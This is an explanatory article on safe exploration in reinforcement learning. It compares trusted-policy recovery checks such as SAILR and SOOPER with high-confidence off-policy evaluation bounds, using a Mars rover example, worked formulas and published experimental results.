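# Trusted policy oversight and high-confidence off-policy evaluation for safe exploration

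## Safe exploration and two ways to certify it

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error when some errors do lasting damage. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking an action that looks worse than the best one it knows. An agent that never explores stays stuck with whatever it happened to learn first.

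A bad guess during exploration loses only a few points in a video game but can crash a helicopter, so researchers have looked for ways to certify exploration before it happens. Trusted policy oversight keeps a reliable controller in reserve and permits only actions from which that controller could still recover. High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses records of past behaviour to estimate how badly a new policy could plausibly perform on average, before anyone runs it.

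### A rover, a slope and some sand

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) opens with a Mars rover that has to collect samples on terrain where the scientific value and safety of each spot are unknown. A much simpler rover example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The rover starts each outing at a base, some distance from a sampling site.

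- At the base, the action *round* leads to a long firm track, and *across* leads to a short sandy slope.
- On the track, *on* leads to the site. The drive is long and leaves time for 6 samples, so the reward is 6.
- On the slope, *on* leads to the site nine times in ten, with time for 10 samples (reward 10). One time in ten the rover slides into deep sand and stays there for good (reward 0, cost 1).
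- On the slope, *back* returns the rover to the base.

Base, track, slope, site and sand are the *states*. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. One outing is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the total reward of one episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

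R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The outings are short, so take γ = 1, and the return is just the number of samples. Since the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, the whole arrangement is a *Markov decision process*. The rover does not know the chances. (If it did, there would be nothing to explore.)

Three policies will be useful:

| Policy | At the base | On the slope | Expected return | Expected cost |
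|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | always *round* | *back* | 6 | 0 |
| Baseline, now in use | *round* 90%, *across* 10% | *on* | 6.3 | 0.01 |
| Proposed | always *across* | *on* | 9 | 0.1 |

On expected return the proposed policy wins easily, and it loses the rover on one outing in ten. The usual remedy is to keep harm out of the reward and count it separately, as a cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, work in this setting, the constrained Markov decision process, where the agent maximises expected return subject to

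E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here c is the cost at each step and d is the *safety budget*. A budget of 0.05 rules out the proposed policy and allows the other two. It is still rather generous, since it would also allow a policy that strands the rover on one outing in twenty. Murali and colleagues set a stricter requirement that every state the agent visits must clear a safety threshold.

Whichever version one picks, it has to hold during learning, so every policy the agent runs must be safe, including the early, poorly trained ones. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) takes this to be the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

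### Why ordinary exploration breaks things

The simplest exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action some small fraction of the time. Another method, R-max, treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it earned the highest possible reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither is designed to avoid danger. An epsilon-greedy rover would wander onto the slope sooner or later. An R-max rover would head there as soon as it had learned the track, because it had no experience of the slope. The paper also argues that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one coherent exploration plan over many steps, could do even more harm than random actions.

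The rover also can't learn from the mistake. Suppose it plans ten crossings to estimate how often the slope gives way. The chance that it ends up in the sand before completing all ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 per cent.

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) trace the strong guarantees of earlier algorithms to the assumption of ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be undone. The sand violates this assumption, and so do most physical systems, which would break before such an algorithm had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel contrast these algorithms with a novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by shutting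 it off.

The novice can do this because she knows something about falling before her first flight, and an agent needs similar prior knowledge. Yang and colleagues call safe exploration almost impossible when the environment is completely unknown, since the agent could discover dangerous transitions only by making them. They also prove that an agent cannot expand beyond the largest region its model certifies as safe unless data from inside that region can improve the model outside it, which requires some continuity in the environment. Murali and colleagues use a simple version of that assumption, that safety changes with distance no faster than a known rate, so a reading well within the safe range at one spot certifies the ground close by. They also have to assume a starting set of states known to be safe, because otherwise the rover could not certify even its first move.

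An accurate simulator would make most of this unnecessary, because a simulated crash does no real damage. Yang and colleagues note that accurate simulators are rarely available in robotics and autonomous driving.

### Six routes, and where the two certificates sit among them

Practitioners often use a cruder method, which is to hard-code an override. When a helicopter comes too close to the ground, for example, a fixed routine overrides the learned policy and spins up the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues grant that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A rule against entering the slope would save the rover only if someone already knew about the sand. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can probably fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

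So they sketch six more general routes:

- *Risk-sensitive performance criteria*: optimise something other than expected return, such as the worst case, or penalise variance.
- *Demonstrations*: learn from an expert's near-optimal behaviour, which leaves the agent less to discover for itself.
- *Simulated exploration*: learn about danger in a simulator, then explore more conservatively outside it.
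- *Bounded exploration*: let the agent do as it likes inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm, as with a quadcopter far above the ground.
- *Trusted policy oversight*: allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover.
- *Human oversight*: check risky actions with a person, which fails if the agent explores too often or too fast for people to keep up.

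The entry on trusted policy oversight is two sentences long and cites no earlier work. The method requires a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and it limits exploration to actions from which recovery is still possible according to the trusted policy. In the entry's example, an aircraft may dive towards the ground as long as it is known to be able to pull out in time.

When the exploring policy proposes another second of diving, the model predicts where the aircraft will be after that second and what would happen if the trusted policy took over from there. High up, the model predicts that the trusted policy would level out safely, so the dive continues. Lower down, it predicts a crash, so the trusted policy takes over *before* that second of diving, while it can still level out. The check never forbids diving itself. For the rover, *across* passes the check because the trusted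 policy can back off the slope. *On* then fails it under a budget of 0.05, because one time in ten it leads to a state from which no policy recovers.

Trusted policy oversight is similar to bounded exploration. Bounded exploration starts from a region known to be safe, whereas trusted policy oversight in effect derives the region from what a particular controller can do. For example, an aircraft may be allowed to dive lower if the trusted controller is a better pilot.

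Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's expected return from data that another policy produced. Amodei and colleagues don't include it in that entry, but they cite *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) in two other places. Under risk-sensitive criteria, they mention the method as a way to make a policy update that is good with high probability. Under bounded exploration, they mention it as a way to keep the probability of a huge negative reward small. The second description seems loose, since the method bounds a policy's *average* return, and a policy with a good average can still cause a rare disaster.

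The list does not include SPIBB, a method that follows the baseline policy where data are scarce, because *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced it three years later.

Still, the three methods belong together because each starts from known behaviour and allows a departure only after a calculation has certified it. Amodei and colleagues come close to this grouping when they discuss a different problem, side effects. They suggest starting with a policy known to be safe but suboptimal and improving from there, and they compare this to both reachability analysis (the study of which states a controller can reach or avoid) and robust policy improvement.

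### One action now, or a whole policy before it runs

We call the certificate behind trusted policy oversight the *recovery check* and the one behind off-policy evaluation the *return bound*. The agent performs the recovery check on its next action at every step of the episode. An analyst computes the return bound for an entire policy from previously collected data, before that policy has controlled anything.

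The recovery check needs a trusted policy and a model with a reliable estimate of its error. For this reason, SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, checks recovery against a pessimistic estimate. The return bound needs logged trajectories and the probability that the *behaviour policy*, the one that produced the log, gave to each action it took, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. Importance sampling uses these probabilities to reweight each logged return by how much more or less likely its trajectory would be under the new policy, called the *evaluation policy*.

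That requirement means the return bound can certify a new policy only if someone has already explored the behavior it would use. Suppose the rover's log came entirely from the trusted policy, which never crosses the slope. The proposed policy always crosses, so every trajectory in the log gets weight zero, and the estimated return is zero. Thomas and colleagues show that the lower bound stays valid in such cases, because missing data can only lower the estimate, but a bound of zero is too low to be useful. The return bound can certify the proposed policy only because the baseline crosses the slope one time in ten, and those were the dangerous outings.

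The two certificates also cover different quantities. The recovery check certifies that expected total cost stays within the safety budget, while the return bound certifies that expected return exceeds some number, typically the baseline's performance. The proposed policy's true expected return is 9 and the baseline's is 6.3, so with enough logged crossings the bound would rise above 6.3 and certify a policy that strands the rover on one outing in ten. The statistics would be correct, but the reward doesn't account for the harm of stranding the rover. If the sand had a reward of −40, the proposed policy's expected return would fall to 5 and the baseline's to 5.9, and a valid bound would almost never certify the change.

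The recovery check has the opposite weakness. It keeps the rover out of the sand, but passing it is no evidence that an action is worth taking.

Which certificate is practical depends mostly on what is available. There is no time to consult a log in the middle of a dive. A hospital may have years of records but no trustworthy model of its patients. Steier (2025) argues in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of probabilistic guarantees, that nobody should deploy a policy learned from such records without quantified confidence that it improves on current practice.

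The return bound can also be used to drive exploration. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) repeatedly certify a new policy, let it act, add the new data to the log, and use the larger log to look for the next policy. Each round moves the agent a little further from its initial policy.

### What "with probability 1 − δ" means

Both certificates can be wrong. Their guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure, often 0.05. For the return bound, write ρ for the true expected return of the new policy and L for the lower bound computed from the data. The guarantee is

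Pr(L ≤ ρ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The true value ρ is fixed, but different logged outings would have produced a different L. Imagine a thousand teams, each of which logs its own outings and computes its own bound with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them get a bound above ρ, and those teams cannot tell that their bound is wrong. This does not mean that the policy misbehaves 5 per cent of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that calling a policy safe expresses a belief about it given the data, not a property of the policy itself. The guarantee is also one-sided, since it limits how bad the average could be but not how good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a bound as a safety certificate, as opposed to a symmetric standard error.

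For the recovery check there are two layers of chance, which are easy to run together. Wendl and colleagues guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that *expected* cost stays within the budget. Even when that guarantee holds, a single episode can go badly. The baseline policy has an expected cost of 0.01, comfortably inside a budget of 0.05, and about one outing in a hundred still ends in the sand. Murali and colleagues promise more, under their own assumptions: with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state at any step. There δ does limit the chance of actual harm. (Readers of Moldovan and Abbeel should also watch the notation, since their δ is the probability that the agent *can* get home, so a high value is good.)

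The chance of certifying a bad policy can also grow as an analyst tests more policies. If an analyst tests two policies and each test errs with probability δ, the chance that at least one bad policy passes can be as high as 2δ. With twenty independent tests of bad policies at δ = 0.05, each with the full permitted error, it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. After a long search, a certificate with a strict error limit for each test can therefore be weak evidence of safety, unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests or holds back data for one final test of a single candidate.

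δ accounts for unlucky data but not for false assumptions. The return bound depends on the future resembling the past, and Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become approximate when the real problem departs from the mathematical model. If a dust storm loosens the slope after the last logged outing, a 95 per cent bound computed from that log applies only to the slope as it was before the storm.

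## Exploring only where a trusted policy can recover

As in the aircraft's dive, the agent takes a proposed action only if a model predicts that the trusted policy could still keep it safe afterwards. Otherwise the trusted policy takes over at once. This handover is safe because the agent entered its current state only after estimating that the trusted policy could keep it safe from there. No check comes before the first step, so the trusted policy has to be safe from the starting state.

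Algorithms differ mainly in what they count as harm and in how they allow for a model that may be wrong.

### One way home for every plausible world

Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method has no trusted policy, so the agent computes its own return policy. They call a policy safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, the return policy would bring it home with at least a chosen probability.

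The agent must use one return policy for all the environments it considers possible. Suppose a rover is in a valley with a single exit, either north or south, and a wrong turn ends in a pit. A way out certainly exists, but the rover has only an even chance of taking it because it doesn't know which direction is right.

Testing the return policy on an average of the possible environments doesn't work either. Suppose a crater wall is equally likely to be one the rover can always climb or one it can never climb. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a rover that keeps trying is sure to get out. The descent therefore looks perfectly safe under the average model, even though the true chance of return is one half.

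Finding the safe policies exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), so Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model and subtract a penalty for every uncertain transition. For the crater wall, this lowers the estimated chance of return from 1 to 0. That is too low, but they prove that the estimate is never too high, as a safety check requires.

They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees, so it could not reverse many descents. They scored each explorer by how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps. The method scored 7,680 with a required return probability of 0.98 and 35,975 with 0.70. Ordinary exploration, which had no return requirement, scored 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Applying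 the 0.98 requirement to the average model did just as badly.

Planning took about 6 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 for ordinary exploration, and the agent had to plan again after every step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept a similar guarantee that the agent could return, but with less computation. Its algorithm starts from points known to be safe and explores outwards with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction.

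Control engineers also use backup policies in model predictive control, where a controller plans a short sequence of actions with a model, carries out the first one and plans again. Wendl and colleagues list several methods with such a backup, the earliest from 2018. These methods guarantee safety, but not that the agent ever finds the best policy.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, combined a backup policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, SAILR, estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability of disaster if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the backup policy afterwards. The backup policy overrides the action when

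Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η,

that is, when the action is riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a small threshold η. On the rover's slope, *on* has a risk of 0.1 and *back* has a risk of 0, so with η = 0.05 the backup policy overrides *on*.

Subtracting the backup policy's own risk avoids pointless interventions. In a state where even the backup policy is certain to fail, the difference is zero and the agent may as well try something else, but a rule based on Q alone would keep overriding the agent. The subtraction also means that the backup policy needs to be safe only from the starting state.

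During training, every override counts as the end of the episode and earns a reward of −1, so the agent learns to avoid overrides and can eventually run without the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy is about as safe as the backup policy. The final policy's return can fall short of the best policy's by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the backup policy would have overridden the best policy, plus a training error. With γ = 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance of an override, the shortfall can reach 10 out of a maximum return of 100, before adding the training error. Wendl and colleagues object that the theory doesn't guarantee that this probability shrinks over time.

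On a simulated running robot, SAILR broke the safety constraint orders of magnitude less often during training than the methods Wagener and colleagues compared it with. One version used a crude override rule based on the predicted height of a body part. It had no violations in training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without the override. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action, in which case the agent had no safe alternative to learn.

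### SOOPER: charging for ignorance

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, limits total expected cost over an episode instead of comparing one action with another. Its model describes the dynamics, a function f that gives the next state, apart from random noise, for each state and action. After each episode n, the agent refits the model to all its data and obtains a central prediction μₙ and an uncertainty σₙ. A candidate function f̃ is *plausible* if it stays within a band around the prediction:

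|f̃(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a),

where βₙ sets the width of the band. The agent keeps only the functions that have stayed inside every band so far, so the set can shrink but never grow. The guarantees require the model to be *well calibrated*, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ the true dynamics never leave the set.

Ideally, the agent would look for the plausible model in which the trusted policy does worst. That search is intractable, so SOOPER simulates the trusted policy in the central model and adds a surcharge wherever the model is unsure:

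Qₙ(s, a) = E[Σₖ γᵏ(c(sₖ, aₖ) + λ‖σₙ(sₖ, aₖ)‖)].

The sum starts with the proposed action a in state s, and the trusted policy chooses every action after that. Wendl and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the true worst case when λ is large enough. The idea is similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's penalty on the average model.

At step t, the exploring policy stays in control as long as

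(discounted cost so far) + γᵗQₙ(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

Suppose the safety budget d is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is 3, all with discounting already applied. If 2 is added for uncertainty, the total is 9 and the agent may act. If 4 is added, the total is 11 and the trusted policy takes over. Only the uncertainty differs between the two cases, so more data could reduce it enough to permit the same action in a later episode.

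Because the rule includes the cost so far, an agent that is careful early in an episode can take a larger risk later. The agent can also visit places that the trusted policy would avoid, if the trusted policy could still get it out at an acceptable cost.

The safety theorem states that expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof starts from the assumption that the trusted policy is within budget at the start under every plausible model. Each action that passes the check leaves enough budget for the trusted policy to finish the episode, so when an action fails, the trusted policy can take over and stay within what remains. The proof also requires the trusted policy to stay in control until the episode ends, so a rover that backs off the slope can't try again in the same episode.

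### How the agent outgrows its trusted policy

An agent that handed control to the trusted policy on the first step of every episode would be perfectly safe but would never improve. To give the agent a reason to do better, SOOPER trains the exploring policy on simulated episodes in the learned model. When the switching rule would call in the trusted policy, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a deliberately low estimate of what the trusted policy would have earned from there.

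Suppose the rover's model is still uncertain about the sandy slope. A simulated crossing ends on the slope with a reward of at most 6, which is what the trusted policy earns by backing off and taking the track. On real outings the rover drives a little way onto the slope, backs off and records how the sand behaved. If the sand is firm enough for the budget, simulated crossings stop ending early and earn up to 10, and the policy learns to cross. If the sand is loose, they keep ending early and the rover gains nothing by going there.

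The size of the final reward matters because SAILR's fixed penalty of −1 trains the agent to avoid handovers, whereas SOOPER's reward roughly reflects what a handover is worth. Wendl and colleagues also tested a version of SOOPER that didn't end simulated episodes at handovers, and its exploring policy kept incurring high costs on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car. With the early endings, SOOPER used the trusted policy less and less as training progressed.

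The agent also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. Without it, the agent might never collect the data needed to certify the best policy, because that data may come from states where the reward looks low. The bonus draws the agent towards unfamiliar states, and the uncertainty penalty in the switching rule limits how far it can explore.

A second theorem concerns *regret*, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best policy that respects the budget. Regret grows at most in proportion to

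Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much the data could still reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would only double the total loss, so the average loss per episode would halve. Γ does grow with N, however, and the average loss is sure to vanish only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. That restricts the result to fairly smooth dynamics. Still, it covers performance *during* learning, while the guarantees for SAILR and for ActSafe, a related algorithm, cover only the final policy.

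### From simulated walkers to a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a cart-pole and a race car. They trained each trusted policy under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then trained the agent under the true dynamics. Across five random seeds, SOOPER satisfied the constraint on every task. It matched or beat every other method that satisfied the constraint, including SAILR.

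In a harder version of the cart-pole task, the agent saw only three stacked greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. It stayed within the constraint and came close to the best possible performance. In another test, the trusted policy was learned from a fixed set of 2 million recorded transitions, without a simulator, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

The most persuasive test used a real remote-controlled race car, running at 60 Hz, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Both the controls and the motion-capture measurements had delays. The trusted policy came from a physics simulator. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the safety constraint throughout training. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trusted policy trained on 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the agent again improved without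 violating the constraint.

They also tested whether a simple emergency brake, which can keep an agent safe but doesn't help it find the goal, would work as a trusted policy. In a navigation task, they halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, making it harder to find. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal, with a hand-written braking routine as its backup, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they had.

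These results are good evidence that the method works on machines of this kind, but weaker evidence about rare accidents. In the simulations, Wendl and colleagues usually measured cost as an average over 128 trajectories, and a single bad crash could be hard to notice in that average.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The trusted policy can come from a simulator, recorded data, expert demonstrations or an engineer. SOOPER's safety theorem requires it to stay within the budget from the starting states under every model considered plausible at the start. If the simulator leaves out deep sand, a policy trained in it won't have learned to handle it, and an initial model built from the same simulator may have the same gap. Wendl and colleagues therefore train cautious policies, for instance by penalising actions whose predicted outcomes differ across randomised versions of the simulator.

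The exploring agent will also take the trusted policy into states that policy seldom visited in training. Poor performance there need not break the safety guarantee, because the check should predict the high cost and prevent the visit. But it limits what the agent can learn. For the full regret result, Wendl and colleagues make the strong assumption that the trusted policy incurs no more cost than the best policy from every state. If the assumption fails, they say, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those from which the trusted policy can still recover. For example, a rover whose trusted policy can't back off the slope would never learn to cross it, even if the sand were firm enough.

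As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, avoid the need for a rescue halfway through an episode. Their agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe and certifies each new policy as a whole before running it. A new policy qualifies if it is close enough to a certified one that even the pessimistic cost estimate stays within budget. The price is an initial phase in which the agent ignores the task's reward and only gathers information, so it may perform badly for a while. (Wendl and colleagues make this criticism, and Yarden As is a lead author of both papers.)

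The theory needs a calibrated model. It uses Gaussian processes, for which calibration follows from assumptions about the dynamics. The experiments instead use an ensemble of neural networks and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice, but the networks could all agree on a wrong prediction, and then the amount added for uncertainty would be small where it should be large. The proof also requires a large λ, since λ contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. In their cart-pole tests, larger values of λ kept the agent within the constraint more consistently, while smaller values gave more reward.

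In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues argue that such surcharges make agents too cautious. Their algorithm draws a finite number of possible dynamics and requires the policy to be safe, with a margin, in every one of them. It must start with a policy that stays below the budget by a fixed margin under all initially plausible dynamics. The guarantee holds if at least one sample is close to the true dynamics, but ensuring this can take a very large number of samples. With four state variables, δ = 0.05 and moderate values for the other constants in their formula (B = 2 and φ = 1), the number is about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report good test results with far fewer samples. People would actually run the algorithm that way, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

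**Known smoothness constants.** SOOPER's theory assumes that the dynamics, reward and cost change gradually, at rates no faster than known constants. Someone has to supply those constants, and the guarantee fails if they are too low. The navigation tasks in the experiments don't fit this assumption, because they assign a cost of 1 the moment the robot hits an object, and no constant can bound the rate of such a jump. The agent still stayed safe in these tasks, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

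A limit on expected cost alone leaves room for rare disasters. ActSafe and the sampling-based method have the same limitation, and Wendl and colleagues leave stricter constraints to future work. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) limits the cost of every step. Its algorithm, MASE, permits an action only if the action's estimated cost plus a margin of error stays below that limit. When no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop and receives a penalty, which is larger the more certain the estimate was.

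This stronger guarantee depends on the stronger assumption that the emergency stop always returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere. That is reasonable for a robot arm in a laboratory, where a person can step in, but no such action exists for an aircraft in a dive. Wachi and colleagues concede that human help may cost too much in hazardous places, and suggest that the agent would then have to learn to return on its own.

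**Resets between episodes.** SOOPER, too, assumes that the agent returns to a starting state after each episode. In a laboratory, someone can carry the car back to the start, but the rover on Mars has to drive back by itself. A limit on cost doesn't ensure that it can, unless being stranded counts as a cost. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run, without resets, as an open problem.

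## Testing a new policy on old data

The return bound starts with importance sampling, which turns a log from the behaviour policy into an estimate of the evaluation policy's expected return.

### Reweighting the log

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability of choosing each action, and the environment's probability of responding with each next state and reward. Both policies face the same environment, so its factors cancel when the analyst divides the trajectory's probability under the evaluation policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. Only the action probabilities remain:

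w(τ) = [πₑ(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [πₑ(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here τ is the trajectory, πₑ(a|s) is the probability that the evaluation policy takes action a in state s, and π_b(a|s) is the same for the behaviour policy. The product w(τ) is the *importance weight*. Multiplying it by the logged return R(τ) gives the importance-weighted return, whose average over everything the behaviour policy could have done is

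Σ P_b(τ) × [Pₑ(τ) / P_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ Pₑ(τ) R(τ).

The right-hand side is the evaluation policy's expected return, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many logs. This holds only if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the evaluation policy might take.

In the rover example, the baseline policy crosses the slope on one outing in ten and the proposed policy always crosses, so a logged crossing has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. A successful crossing has a return of 10, so it counts as 10 × 10 = 100. All other outings count as 0, because outings on the track have zero weight and lost rovers have zero return. Nine outings in a hundred are successful crossings, so the average is 0.09 × 100 = 9. This equals the proposed policy's expected return, although each single outing counts as either 0 or 100.

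The spread gets much worse in longer episodes. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.5 and the old policy took it with probability 0.1, the ratio is 5. Twenty such steps give a weight of 5²⁰, about 9.5 × 10¹³. The old policy would almost never produce that trajectory, so it won't be in a realistic log, and the estimate tends to come out too low. If the trajectory did appear, it would far outweigh everything else in the log.

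### Capping the largest values

To get from an average to a lower bound, the analyst subtracts a margin for bad luck. Thomas and colleagues first rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of trajectories and b is the largest possible weighted return. For the rover, b is 10, and the rescaled expected returns are 0.9 for the proposed policy and 0.63 for the baseline. If the log happens to give the correct average, the lower bound passes 0.63 after about 2,050 outings at δ = 0.05. About 20 of those outings would have ended in the sand.

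That margin is too wide to be useful when b is large. Thomas and colleagues used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with episodes of at most 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest in 100,000 trajectories was about 316.

Their solution is to cap the weighted returns. They use one twentieth of the trajectories to choose a cap c, looking for the value likely to give the highest bound. In the other nineteen twentieths, they replace each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c) and apply an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the data:

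L = Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Ȳ and V are the average and variance of the capped values, and n is now the number of trajectories in the larger part only. The formula no longer includes the huge b.

Capping is safe because Y is never larger than X, so any lower bound on the true average of Y is also a lower bound on the true average of X. A low cap discards some of the return, while a high one makes the last term larger. In the mountain-car test the best cap was around 100, which makes the last term about 0.009. The cap has to be chosen using separate data because the inequality assumes a fixed c, and an analyst who tried many caps on the same data could pick one that made the policy look better than it is.

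The average weighted return in that test was 0.191. The four methods gave very different 95 per cent lower bounds from the same 100,000 trajectories:

| Method | What drives the margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein (new) | the chosen cap | 0.154 |
| Anderson | the largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Maurer–Pontil empirical Bernstein | largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
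| Hoeffding | largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

Returns can't be negative here, so the last two bounds are true but uninformative. Anderson's method does reasonably well, but it requires every trajectory to come from the same behaviour policy, whereas the new method can combine logs from several.

Thomas and colleagues also tried a harder problem, choosing which of two classes of advertisement to show visitors to a website. They used a simulator fitted to real data from a large company's site. Users clicked on only about 0.38 per cent of the advertisements, so most trajectories contained no reward. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086, about 12 per cent more. After 2 million trajectories the lower bound was 0.077, just enough to certify some improvement, but Thomas and colleagues thought the gain might be too small to justify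 the cost of switching. With 5 million trajectories the bound rose to 0.0803, enough to certify a gain of about 5 per cent.

A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect millions of trajectories, but most robots and hospitals can't. Better estimators reduce the number needed. In a similar simulation, Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, certified a click rate of 0.447 per cent from 100,000 trajectories, when the old policy's rate was 0.432 per cent. The estimator used there weights each reward only by the ratios for actions up to that point, so later ratios don't affect early rewards.

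### From evaluation to exploration

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, describes an algorithm that searches for a new policy as well as computing a lower bound on its performance. The algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories to choose one candidate and the rest to compute the candidate's lower bound. If the bound is below the required performance, usually an estimate of the initial policy's performance, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the initial policy stays in place.

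The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass the test. With little data, it tends to find candidates that look excellent by luck and then fail. The algorithm can therefore limit how far a candidate may move from the initial policy, using cross-validation to choose the limit. On mountain car, this reduced the data needed for a certified improvement from 900 trajectories to 400.

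Those figures are for the capped bound. Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate methods, a t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the log to see how much the average varies). With the bootstrap, they found improvements using as few as 50 trajectories, but its error rate can exceed δ, so the guarantee is no longer exact.

A loop called Daedalus explores by repeating the procedure. Data from each certified policy make it easier to evaluate similar, better policies. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and the approximate bounds, a single search reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

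Every round is another chance to certify a bad policy. The 2015 paper put the probability of at least one such error over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ, the sum of the limits for the separate rounds. At δ = 0.05, the limit after ten rounds is therefore 50 per cent instead of 10, and after twenty rounds it reaches 100 per cent and provides no guarantee. The true probability may be lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 40 per cent after ten rounds. However, the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether that formula still holds.

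The fix loosens the bound only moderately if the analyst knows the number of rounds in advance. Setting δ = 0.005 in each of ten rounds keeps the total probability of error to at most 5 per cent. Since δ enters the capped bound only through ln(2/δ), the variance term grows by about 27 per cent.

The experiments also differ from the theorem in a second way: they used a version of Daedalus that keeps its test data after adopting a new policy, whereas the theorem covers a version that discards them. The retained data can influence the choice of a later candidate and then help to certify it. Thomas and colleagues expected this effect to be small compared with how conservative the capped bound already is. They found error rates below 0.6 per cent on mountain car and no errors in the other two tasks.

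Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a stricter deployment rule. In a contextual bandit each decision is an episode of its own: a search engine receives a query, shows a ranking and records the clicks. Their algorithm, SEA, replaces the deployed policy only when

lower bound for the new policy ≥ upper bound for the deployed policy.

This allows for error in both estimates. A bad deployment can happen only if at least one of the two bounds fails, so its probability is at most 2δ at any one check. But SEA checks after every query, so the probability of at least one mistake over a long run can be higher. SEA also tests each new policy on the log used to train it, which undermines the proof because the bounds assume the policy was chosen without using those data.

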